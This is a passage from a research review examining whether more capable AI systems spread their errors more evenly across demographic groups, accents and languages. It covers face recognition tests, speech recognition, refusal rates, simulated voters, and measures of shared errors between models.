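Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for NIST, tested 189 programs from 99 developers on photographs of 8.49 million people. The most accurate programs made far fewer errors, so the researchers expected them to have smaller differences between groups. Some highly accurate programs for searching databases had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. NIST adds in its summary that, of these programs, those with the most equal results across groups also ranked among the most accurate.

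These programs show that a strong model doesn't have to concentrate its errors, but they don't show that accuracy spreads errors evenly. When error rates are low, the gap between groups is small, but the ratio can still be large. Unlike other programs, those that search a database can use the rest of it to adjust a score. For instance, a high score is weaker evidence of a match if the face looks like many others. The evenness may come from such adjustments rather than from general accuracy.

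Most programs in the 2019 tests had error rates that differed widely between demographic groups. False match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. False matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. They were also more common for women than for men, and for children and old people than for middle-aged adults.

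Large differences remained six years later. In a guide to its results updated in December 2025, NIST points to one program that produces about 200 times as many false matches for East Asian women as for East European women. For another program, no group's rate is more than 3 times the rate for East European women. NIST sets the threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for an East European woman who isn't in the database produces a false match. At 200 times that rate, about two in five searches for an East Asian woman who isn't in the database would produce one.

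Some of the difference comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore has about 3.4 times as many chances to find a lookalike. Dividing by 3.4 reduces the factor of 200 to about 60, and a factor of 3 for East Asian women is no more than the difference in numbers would produce by itself. West African women are few in the database, and after a similar adjustment NIST finds that their false match rate is about 60 times that of European women with one program and about 4 times with another.

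The rarity of errors can't explain why one program's errors are spread so much less evenly than the other's. NIST compares both programs at the same false match rate for East European women, so any effect of rare errors on the ratio applies equally to both. On the bell-curve scale, a factor of 200 at that rate is about 2.6 standard deviations, and a factor of 3 is about 0.4.

Differences can be even larger between narrower groups. One program in the guide, innovatrics_011, confuses two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, but two Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

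Even much lower rates matter in a database search, because each search makes many comparisons. NIST gives an example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The program falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A woman who isn't in the database then has nearly a 20% chance of matching someone in it, while a man has less than a 1% chance. Women get most of the false matches even though they are the minority in the database.

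Missed matches have a different cause and often affect different people. NIST attributes them largely to poor image quality, which can result from bad lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall. In the 2019 tests, white and African American people had the fewest missed matches in US police photographs, which were taken under standard conditions. In lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more missed matches. Better cameras could therefore reduce this difference, but false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs.

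Whether missed matches or false matches matter more depends on the use. At a passport gate, a missed match usually means the traveler has to try again. When a shop or stadium searches for people on a watchlist, almost no one it scans is on the list, so uneven false matches mostly harm bystanders. A program can miss matches at similar rates across groups and still lead to false accusations mostly against one group.

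### What training data can change

NIST says false match rates are uneven because developers don't train programs on diverse enough faces and don't train them to equalise those rates. The 2019 results fit the first reason, since several programs developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. But Grother and colleagues did not control which data the developers used for training, so the comparison only suggests that the data is the cause.

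If it is, more pictures from a group should reduce the errors on that group. Rolf and colleagues proposed a scaling law for this in 2021, in which a group's loss (a measure of error) depends on both the amount of data from the group and the total amount of data. A simple law of this kind is

loss on group *g* = A × n_g^(−p) + B × n^(−q) + C

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number of examples, and A, B, C, p and q are constants fitted separately for each group. The first term is the error that only the group's own data can remove. The second is the error that anyone's data can remove, and C is what would remain however much data the developers collected.

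Suppose only the first term matters, p is 0.5, and the other constants are the same for both groups. A group with a ninth as many examples as the other then has three times the loss, because √9 = 3. Collecting 100 times as much data in the same proportions cuts both groups' losses to a tenth, so the gap shrinks but the ratio stays at 3. Developers have to change the proportions to lower the ratio. If the second term dominates, the proportions hardly matter and any additional data helps both groups.

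Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found such laws hard to use. They took partly trained models and trained them further on 11 versions of each dataset. The versions were the same size, but one group's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The tasks included reading chest X-rays, detecting skin disease and recognising toxic comments. Power laws fitted poorly, and small changes in the data produced very different constants, so the researchers used straight lines instead. They attribute the problem to small samples and large differences in how groups behave, and note that Rolf and colleagues had reported the same instability. The poor fit makes it hard to predict how much data a group needs, but it doesn't show that a group's own data is unimportant.

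Including a group in the further training did not always improve accuracy on that group. The chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not the further training included any, but the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source. Neither a group's share of the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit.

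Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. If it represents old and young patients' X-rays similarly, what it learns from one group will carry over to the other; otherwise, it needs examples of both. Their experiments support this, and they also prove a limited version. If only the model's last layer changes during training and the model represents two groups almost identically, changing the mix of training data cannot change either group's accuracy much.

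Retraining only the last layer is also one of the most successful remedies for uneven errors across regions. The last layer turns a model's internal description of a picture into an answer, and retraining it takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. Richards and colleagues retrained the ViT's last layer on DollarStreet pictures that they kept separate from the test. The distances below are calculated the same way as before.

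| Test | | Average accuracy | Gap between regions | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | Before | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 0.57 |
| | After | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 0.18 |
| GeoDE | Before | 65.4% | 4.9 points | 0.13 |
| | After | 77.0% | 1.6 points | 0.05 |

The rise in accuracy alone doesn't explain why the gap shrank on DollarStreet. Accuracies of 23% and 77% are equally far from 50%, so with a fixed distance the gap would have stayed at about 17 points. Some of the gain must come from training the ViT on DollarStreet's own labels, which removed the need to translate from ImageNet's. But the gap also shrank on GeoDE, whose pictures weren't used in the retraining. The GeoDE test covered only the categories that the two collections share, and the researchers don't call the method a complete solution, because collections like these contain so few kinds of object.

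General techniques for making models more robust did much less. Richards and colleagues compared five on a ResNet. Only one, which mixes several altered copies of each training picture, reduced the gap on both collections, by 0.9 points on DollarStreet and 1.9 points on GeoDE.

Developers can also select better data before training. DINOv2, a mid-sized model trained on automatically selected images, had the smallest GeoDE gap of the 98 models, at 2.5 points, but its gap on DollarStreet was still large. In the vision-language study, models trained on a selected dataset called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the roughly 25-point difference to data selection alone.

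Other figures in the same study cast doubt on that. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another selected dataset of similar size, averaged only 49.7%, less than those trained on the unfiltered one. Models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of a billion-example dataset both averaged 62.0%, although on CelebA those trained on the filtered version scored much higher, at 81.1% against 52.7%. These averages also cover different mixtures of models, so the models' designs may account for part of any difference.

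Data selection can make errors less evenly distributed, depending on what it selects for. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select the 5 billion English examples whose pictures and text matched best, and compared them with a random English sample of the same size. Training on the filtered data gave better results on standard tests such as ImageNet, so a developer who judged the filter by ImageNet accuracy would have kept it. But the filtered data also gave worse results on tests of cultural diversity and widened disparities between groups.

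Changing the proportions directly worked better. Seven languages, including Maori, Telugu and Swahili, together made up 0.8% of Wang and colleagues' data. When the researchers raised each to 1%, the model got better at matching pictures with captions in those languages and only slightly worse in the more common ones.

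## Language models: which groups the remaining errors fall on

A language model can fail its users, for instance by mistranscribing speech in their accent or working badly in their language. It can also fail the people its users ask about, by insulting them on request or predicting their opinions wrongly. The evidence that gaps between groups narrow as models improve is strongest for groups of users.

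### Speech recognition

Many programs that turn speech into text now contain a language model. The usual measure of their errors is the *word error rate*, the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found average rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial programs, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), which presents a design for handling emergency calls from Caribbean speakers.

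*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer programs. In one set of about 26,000 recordings, people in the US read the same sentences, so differences in wording can't explain differences in error rates between ethnic groups. Another set has about 16,000 recordings by volunteers, covering six accents. In the table, the ratio is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest, and the arrows run from smaller to larger versions of a program.

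| Program | Parameters (billions) | Error rate, US speakers | Ratio, ethnic groups | Error rate, varied accents | Ratio, accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 → 1.7 | 5.9% → 4.7% | 3.68 → 3.03 | 10.1% → 7.8% | 2.72 → 1.82 |
| Whisper | 0.2 → 0.8 → 1.5 | 11.5% → 8.8% → 7.8% | 4.04 → 3.28 → 3.13 | 16.6% → 12.6% → 11.0% | 3.23 → 3.15 → 5.34 |
| Granite | 2 → 8 | 9.0% → 8.0% | 2.53 → 2.28 | 10.1% → 10.9% | 3.30 → 3.74 |

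In all three families, the larger programs made fewer errors and had a smaller ratio between ethnic groups' error rates. This is good evidence against the thesis, because in the bell-curve model the ratio rises when errors become rarer, even if nothing else changes. Black speakers still had the highest error rate in all nine programs.

Whisper's results on accents are a real example of model B, the invented model that improves overall but gets worse for one group. From the medium to the large version, the overall error rate fell from 12.6% to 11.0%, while the rate for speakers with Indian accents rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. The large version misheard fewer of these speakers' words but added far more words that nobody had said, and these made up half of its errors on Indian accents. Many of the added words came from the program getting stuck and repeating a phrase. One such loop can add dozens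 of words, so a few of the 511 recordings may account for much of the rise. All five newer programs, which use a ready-made language model, added far fewer words on the same recordings, so capable programs in general do not share Whisper's failure.

A comparison between generations looks less favourable than one between sizes. Wav2Vec2, the oldest design in the study, has a ratio of only 1.58 between ethnic groups, but it gets 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. The larger Qwen3-ASR has a ratio of 3.03, with error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. If the distance between groups on the bell-curve scale had stayed the same, the ratio would have risen to about 2.4, so arithmetic explains somewhat more than half of the increase. (The scale is only a rough guide here, because a word error rate is not a share of questions passed or failed.)

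Ginjala and colleagues also, in effect, tested that arithmetic directly. They deleted 30% of the sound from each recording, which made every program perform much worse without changing the program. The ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine programs, by 21% to 64%. Noise could have the opposite effect on accents: moderate noise raised the ratio between accents from 1.82 to 2.96 for the larger Qwen3-ASR, which was the most even program on clean recordings.

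Newer programs have not reliably closed the gap in error rates between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 programs released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between standard British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream US English and Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets. Some new programs did far worse on a minority accent than earlier ones had, by as much as 65 points, while accuracy on mainstream US English stayed reliably high.

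Metzger and colleagues blame the benchmarks. Accents figured in only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for these programs, so a developer could make a program much worse at one accent without noticing. Their explanation is plausible, but release date is a poor measure of capability here. Some of the programs had aims other than accurate English, such as covering more languages, and their developers acknowledged that the older Whisper beat them on some standard tests. With only 16 programs, a correlation must also be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate narrowing of the gap.

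Training on a group's own speech can help more than making the model larger. *TRIDENT* cites work on Jamaican Patois in which the large version of Whisper had an error rate of 89%, while the medium version, about half the size, had a rate of 30% after further training on Patois recordings. *TRIDENT* also cites this work as showing that more data helps more than a larger model, but the difference is small in the fitted formula, where doubling the Patois data cuts the error rate by about 17% and doubling the model's size cuts it by about 16%.

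### Performance across languages

Newer models have narrowed the translation gap between high-resource languages, which have plenty of text for models to learn from, and low-resource languages, which have little. Across the model releases that *M-GATE* (2026) covers, average scores rose from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource languages and from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource ones. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

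*M-GATE* cautions that part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since a score of 0.82 has little room to rise. But the ceiling can't explain all of it. If a perfect score is 1, the shortfall shrank by 27% in low-resource languages and by only 17% in high-resource ones. The languages that models handled worst improved faster even relative to their room for improvement, which is the opposite of what the thesis predicts and of what a fixed distance would produce.

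Results for current models are less encouraging. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) had five models answer questions about the same evidence in English and 16 other languages, and scored how closely their wording matched a reference answer. All five did worse outside English, by 0.077 on average, and the loss was generally larger for languages with fewer resources. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score, at 0.489, but lost the most in other languages. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower in English and lost less. A comparison of five models from different companies can't show whether Claude Sonnet 5's larger loss comes from being better at English or from its company's choice of training data.

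Some language gaps come from faulty tests. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), leading models scored well above 90% on a maths test in English, but GPT-5 lost 17.6% of its performance in French and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15.2%. Some models did worse in French than in Swahili or Telugu, although French has far more training text, and they did well in Russian. The paper traces skewed results like these to translation errors and details of the evaluation. A mistranslated question, like a wrong answer key, penalises every strong model in the same way, and the resulting errors can look like a shared weakness.

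A gap between languages remains when the tests are better matched. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) built maths problems from the same templates in each language and checked every stage of the solutions. With each additional standard deviation in a language's resources, the odds of reading the right numbers from the problem rose by a factor of about 1.4, the odds of correct intermediate steps by 1.6 and the odds of a correct final answer by 2.2. So the models had trouble with more than understanding the question. They were also less likely in some languages to put the answer in a box as instructed, doing so 77.1% of the time in Marathi and 94.5% in German. A grader that checks only the box would count some right answers as wrong.

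The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Aya-expanse-32B, a model marketed as multilingual, had an average gap of 5.9 points between English, Spanish and French on ordinary benchmarks. On a test of following instructions, the gap was 25.9 points. Anyone who compares an old model's gap on one test with a new model's gap on another could therefore mistake a difference between the tests for a difference between the models.

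### Refusing to produce hateful content

The best evidence of a growing gap between the groups people ask models about comes from *Safety Is Not Universal* by Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026). They gave 14 models almost 44,000 requests, in English and Portuguese, each designed to get hateful content about one of 16 minority groups, and measured how often each model refused. Qwen3's average refusal rate on the English requests rose from 2% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 32 billion, while the standard deviation of that rate across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

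| Model | Average refusal rate | Standard deviation across groups | Deviation ÷ average | Deviation on the bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 points | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16% | 6.2 points | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 9.5 points | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 5.9 points | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The spread between groups roughly doubled even relative to the average. Rates near zero still have some room to differ. If the small model had refused 26% of requests about one group and none about the other 12 in the English test, its average would still have been 2%, but the standard deviation would have been 6.9 points. A fixed distance between groups on the bell-curve scale doesn't explain the change, because it would have raised the standard deviation to only about 2 points.

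Chance doesn't explain the relative growth. With about 2,000 requests per group and a rate of 2%, chance alone would produce a deviation of about 0.3 points. Most of the small model's 0.4-point deviation may therefore be noise, and removing that noise would make the relative growth larger.

Grading errors are a more serious problem. Three models voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and in English they agreed with human graders 91% of the time. If they mistook only 2% of harmful answers for refusals, the small model may not have refused anything. A model that protects nobody will show no difference between groups, so its evenness is little evidence of how it treats them. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a similar effect in low-resource languages, where the gap between two ways of testing a model's grasp of grammar was small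 at every model size because the models were close to guessing.

The safest conclusion is that the larger Qwen model's new refusals were mostly for requests about some groups, not that scaling made an even-handed model uneven. The larger model refused 31% of requests about Black people, but only 7% of those about people with mental disabilities and 8% of those about people with physical disabilities. Even the two disability groups were probably better off than with the small model, so the pattern is closer to model A than to model B. The relative difference between groups also looks much smaller if one counts harmful answers instead of refusals. The model gave harmful answers to 93% of requests about people with mental disabilities and 69% of those about Black people, a ratio of 1.35.

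Disparity rose with size in the Gemma and Llama families too, from 2.5 points in the smallest Gemma model to 9.5 in the largest. But Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, refused more often than the largest Qwen and Gemma models and spread its refusals more evenly, so training matters as well as size.

Brito and colleagues built the requests about each group from different hateful texts, so some groups' requests may have been easier to recognise as hateful. Cases that are identical except for the group, like the paired patient vignettes that researchers use in medicine, avoid this problem. The study also had no harmless requests, so a model that refused every request that mentioned a certain group would have got the best possible score for that group.

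### Choosing between groups

Models sometimes treat groups differently only when they have to choose between them. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked models about one group at a time, as in "Should the school hire Mary?", and then made them choose between Mary and James. The questions didn't contain enough information to determine an answer. On most of the five main benchmarks, models treated men and women similarly when asked about them separately but had clear preferences when they had to choose.

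The researchers measured preference as the share of choices that went to one group minus the share that went to the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always chooses the same group. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.77 on questions about who should receive a benefit, choosing the woman almost nine times in ten.

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested whether preferences between groups grow with model size by comparing 12 models on five benchmarks and three attributes: gender, race and religion. When models had to choose between groups, larger models tended to have stronger preferences in all 15 combinations of benchmark and attribute. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.84, and 9 were statistically significant. When the researchers asked about each group separately, only 1 correlation was significant. Twelve models is a small sample, and they are not independent, because the analysis included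 only families with at least two sizes and models in a family tend to share data and training methods.

A stronger preference does not always go against the disadvantaged group. One of the highest correlations with size, 0.82, was for gender on the questions about benefits, where models generally favoured women. A preference is also not an error in the usual sense, since these questions have no right answer. When the researchers added enough information to determine the answer, models tended to choose it, and the difference between the two settings disappeared.

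The preferences also depend on how people use the model. Llama 3.1 70B's score on the questions about benefits fell from 0.77 to 0.24 when it was not told to reason step by step. Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have stronger preferences partly because they reason better and use that reasoning to justify a choice. When Llama 3.1 70B could decline to answer, it did so 92% of the time, and its preference in the remaining answers fell to 0.33. But on a benchmark of stereotypes taken from Reddit, it declined only 20% of the time and its preference did not weaken.

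### Predicting what groups think

Researchers and pollsters increasingly use language models to stand in for people, but a small overall error can hide large errors for different groups that cancel out. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B short profiles of real survey respondents and had them predict how each person had voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among all respondents was never off by more than 3.1 points, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points. In 2016, its estimate was 9.4 points too low for men and 8.6 points too high for women, while the overall figure was almost exactly right.

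Running the models five times and taking a majority vote did not reduce the error for the racial group with the highest error. Claude gave the same answer on all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, so nearly all of its error came from bias rather than variance.

The models seem to give some labels in the profile too much weight. Claude's predicted gap between men and women was about three times the real one. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the 2020 profiles, Claude's largest error for either sex fell by 42%, with almost no loss of accuracy on individual votes. But removing race raised the average error across racial groups by about 40%. An instruction not to under-represent the views of the voter's racial or ethnic community raised Claude's 2020 error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

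When the researchers split each racial group by gender, Claude's worst error rose to between 13.9 and 17.5 points, depending on the election. But smaller groups give noisier estimates, so the worst error among many small groups will look large even if gender makes no difference. To check for this, they shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times and recorded the worst error each time. Shuffling keeps every group the same size but breaks any link between gender and error.

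For Llama, the real worst error was larger than chance would usually produce only in 2016. For Claude, shuffled labels gave a worst error at least as large as the real one only 1% of the time for the 2012 election and 2.5% of the time for 2016, but practically every time for 2020. The 2020 figure was so high because Claude's error for the 89 Native American voters was already 13.5 points, so any way of dividing them in two leaves at least one part with an error that large. The real split gave a worst error of 14.3 points, only slightly more.

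The study shows that averages can hide errors about groups, but it does not show that they hide more as models become more capable. It compares only two models, and the more capable one was not consistently worse. Claude's largest error for either sex was smaller than Llama's in 2012 and 2016 but about twice as large in 2020.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared each model's spread of ratings with those of people from different groups. Among post-trained models, larger ones matched people's ratings much better overall (the correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.85). But telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not work any better in larger models.

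On average, that instruction made almost no difference to the post-trained models, but this was again because it had opposite effects for different groups. The models' ratings moved slightly closer to those of white people and men and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. As with the simulated voters, the models exaggerated differences between groups. Black people rated texts 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction to answer as a Black person raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were very close to average, but the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

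Occhipinti and colleagues also found that post-training narrowed some gaps, even though it made the models worse at representing some groups on request. When no group was mentioned, the models matched white raters better than Black raters by 0.089 before post-training and by 0.047 after it, and their overall match with people improved.

*From Fallback to Frontline* found that more specific groups are not always harder to predict. GPT-5.1's error was larger for college-educated Black or Latino women than for college-educated people in general, and bias explains the difference. For less-educated men of Generation Z, both bias and variance were smaller than for the generation as a whole. The paper suggests that the training data may represent these men well. Larger models generally made better predictions, but some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other families.

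The same paper offers some support for the part of the thesis about repetition, though it compares stages of training instead of model sizes. It compares predictions from Gemma 3 12B before and after post-training of what share of women would find a comment toxic. Post-training cut the variance of the predictions by a factor of 33 and reduced their total error. But the error in the average prediction rose from 0.9 to 9.8 percentage points, and most of the remaining error was bias.

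## Errors that different models share

A second model can catch the first one's errors only if it doesn't make the same errors. How often two models are both right or both wrong doesn't reliably show whether they share errors, because chance agreement rises with accuracy. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree in this way 82% of the time even if their errors are independent.

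Three measures allow for this in different ways. Suppose pairs of models take a test of 3,000 four-option questions, and each model makes 300 errors.

| | Unrelated models | Often fail the same questions | Often fail the same questions with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Questions both get wrong with the same answer | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Both right or both wrong | 82% | 88% | 88% |
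| Error consistency | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 33% | 75% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Geirhos and colleagues proposed *error consistency* in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

error consistency = (c − e) ÷ (1 − e), where e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here c is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, e is the share expected by chance, and a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. In the last two columns, the measure is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. It gives both pairs of models the same score because it ignores which wrong answer each model gave.

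Kim and colleagues mainly use *agreement when both are wrong*. They take only the questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same answer. If a question has k options and the models pick among the wrong ones at random, they will agree 1 ÷ (k − 1) of the time, or a third of the time with four options. This measure ignores how often the models fail together, so the pair in the middle column looks unrelated.

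Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to capture both kinds of overlap. It has the same form as error consistency, but c and e now refer to choosing the same option:

c = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

e = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 ÷ (k − 1)

Here p₁(o) is the probability that the first model gives to option o, the sum runs over all options, and p̄₁ is the average probability that the first model gives to the right option. Because the measure uses probabilities, two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options count as nearly alike, although their top answers differ. In the table, each model puts all its probability on one option.

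### Do stronger models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The 60% agreement when two models were both wrong comes from HELM, where every question has four options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Résumés have no answer key, so they rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and measured how strongly the models' deviations from those ratings correlated with one another.

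They then used regression to estimate how shared error depends on accuracy. The table below applies their coefficients to pairs of models from different companies. "Weaker" and "stronger" mean one standard deviation below and above average accuracy.

| | Both weaker | Both average | Both stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, agreement when both are wrong | 52% | 60% | 74% |
| Hugging Face, agreement when both are wrong | 39% | 40% | 45% |
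| Résumés, correlation of errors | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

More accurate models share more errors in all three datasets, but the trend is steep only on HELM. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same underlying architecture adds 8 points to a pair's agreement and coming from the same company adds 7, so a pair's origin matters more than its accuracy. Some pairs agree for no known reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

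A faulty answer key could also make *agreement when both are wrong* rise steeply with model accuracy. Suppose 3% of the questions on a four-option test have the wrong answer in the key, and the models' errors are otherwise unrelated. Among the questions where the key marks both models wrong, two models that truly get 60% right will give the same answer 36% of the time. For two models that truly get 95% right, the figure is 89%, because both were in fact right on most of these questions.

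Wrong answer keys don't explain every shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, and removing them barely changed the errors the models shared. But those models were weak, and weak models make more real errors than are caused by mistakes in the key.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to look for the trend. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, then compared each model with others in its band from different developers, so that models built from one another would not inflate the result. Average similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both sets and within individual subjects. The rise was steeper among post-trained models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty was not an important factor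 in the trend.

### When difficulty looks like a shared error

That check may not be enough, because a test that mixes easy and hard questions can make models look alike even if similarity is no higher on the hard ones. Suppose each question on a test has ten options and half the questions are easy. Two weak models guess every answer, so each gets 10% right, and their error consistency and CAPA are both 0. Two stronger models know all the easy answers and guess the rest, so each gets 55% right. Their error consistency is 0.82 and their CAPA is 0.33. Similarity has risen with capability, even though the stronger models guess independently and share no misconceptions.

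The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong stays at chance in this example. But this measure has a related problem, because one wrong option may be more tempting than the others to anyone who doesn't know the answer.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the apparent similarity survives once the null model includes difficulty. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and that of Kim and colleagues.) They used *item response theory*, the educational-testing technique that also helps to find faulty answer keys. In their version,

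probability that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 will get an easy item (d = 1) right 93% of the time and a hard one (d = −1) right 31% of the time. Two such models will both fail the hard item 48% of the time and the easy one 0.4% of the time, with no connection between them beyond their equal ability.

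After fitting these numbers, the researchers subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If ability and difficulty explain all the agreement between models, one model's differences will not correlate with another's. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so the fit also accounts for how tempting each wrong option is.

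One analysis applied a null model to results from 72 AI models on HELM and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When the null model treated every item as equally difficult, the residuals correlated strongly across AI models, in line with earlier studies. When it let difficulty vary, the correlations became much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Under this version of the null model, much of what looked like shared error comes from AI models succeeding on easy items and failing on hard ones.

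Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found something similar by looking for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation of the answer options, the remaining pattern was barely significant.

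In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlated at 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because if two forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 80 points in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. But all three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average, which unpredictable events alone wouldn't cause.

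### A null model can explain too much

Jo and colleagues prove with a simple construction that a flexible enough null model can explain any agreement, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that models are independent. For each question, their null model assigns a probability of 1 to every model that got it right and 0 to every model that got it wrong. Nothing is left to chance, so the models count as independent given these probabilities, yet the null model reproduces the results exactly. The same thing happens gradually in real data. When the researchers gave each model several kinds of ability instead of one, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero as the number of abilities grew.

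Researchers have to decide which kinds of agreement the null model may explain. Suppose every language model gets a question wrong because they were all trained on the same false claim. A null model based on item response theory will treat the question as hard and attribute the shared error to its difficulty, so the results won't show the shared misconception.

Adjusting for question difficulty is especially likely to hide shared errors when the models are alike, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If ten copies of one model take a test, each question will have either ten right answers or none. Researchers will then estimate that every question is very easy or nearly impossible, and they will find no excess agreement even though the models are identical.

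Jo and colleagues showed this in a second experiment, in which they trained 57 programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were of two other types. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the correlations between them looked like noise, although programs of the same type should make similar mistakes. The correlations appeared as they added the other types, and then 25 artificial test-takers for which all questions were equally hard. Likewise, OpenAI's models on HELM looked unrelated when analysed alone, and more alike when the analysis included other companies' models.

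The low correlations on HELM in the first experiment could therefore mean either that the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are all so alike that their shared errors are mistaken for the effect of difficulty. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which is true.

### What remains of the claim

The Hugging Face data are clearer, probably because the models come from a wider range of developers. When Jo and colleagues allowed each model two kinds of ability, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters lined up with developer and model family, but not with overall accuracy, and differences between subjects such as maths and reading didn't explain them. The researchers conclude that some of the sharing is real, since the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why models cluster by origin.

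A comparison between kinds of model also suggests that difficulty only partly explains shared errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared how several generative language models and RoBERTa, an older type of model that does not generate text, classified documents. On one set of documents, pairs of generative models had an average error overlap of 0.52, which is the number of documents both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. Unrelated errors would have given about 0.13. In two of the three tasks, generative models overlapped about 2.2 times as much with each other as with RoBERTa. If the documents were just hard, RoBERTa should have failed on them too. However, a model like RoBERTa normally learns a task from labelled examples, so it may have picked up the labellers' habits.

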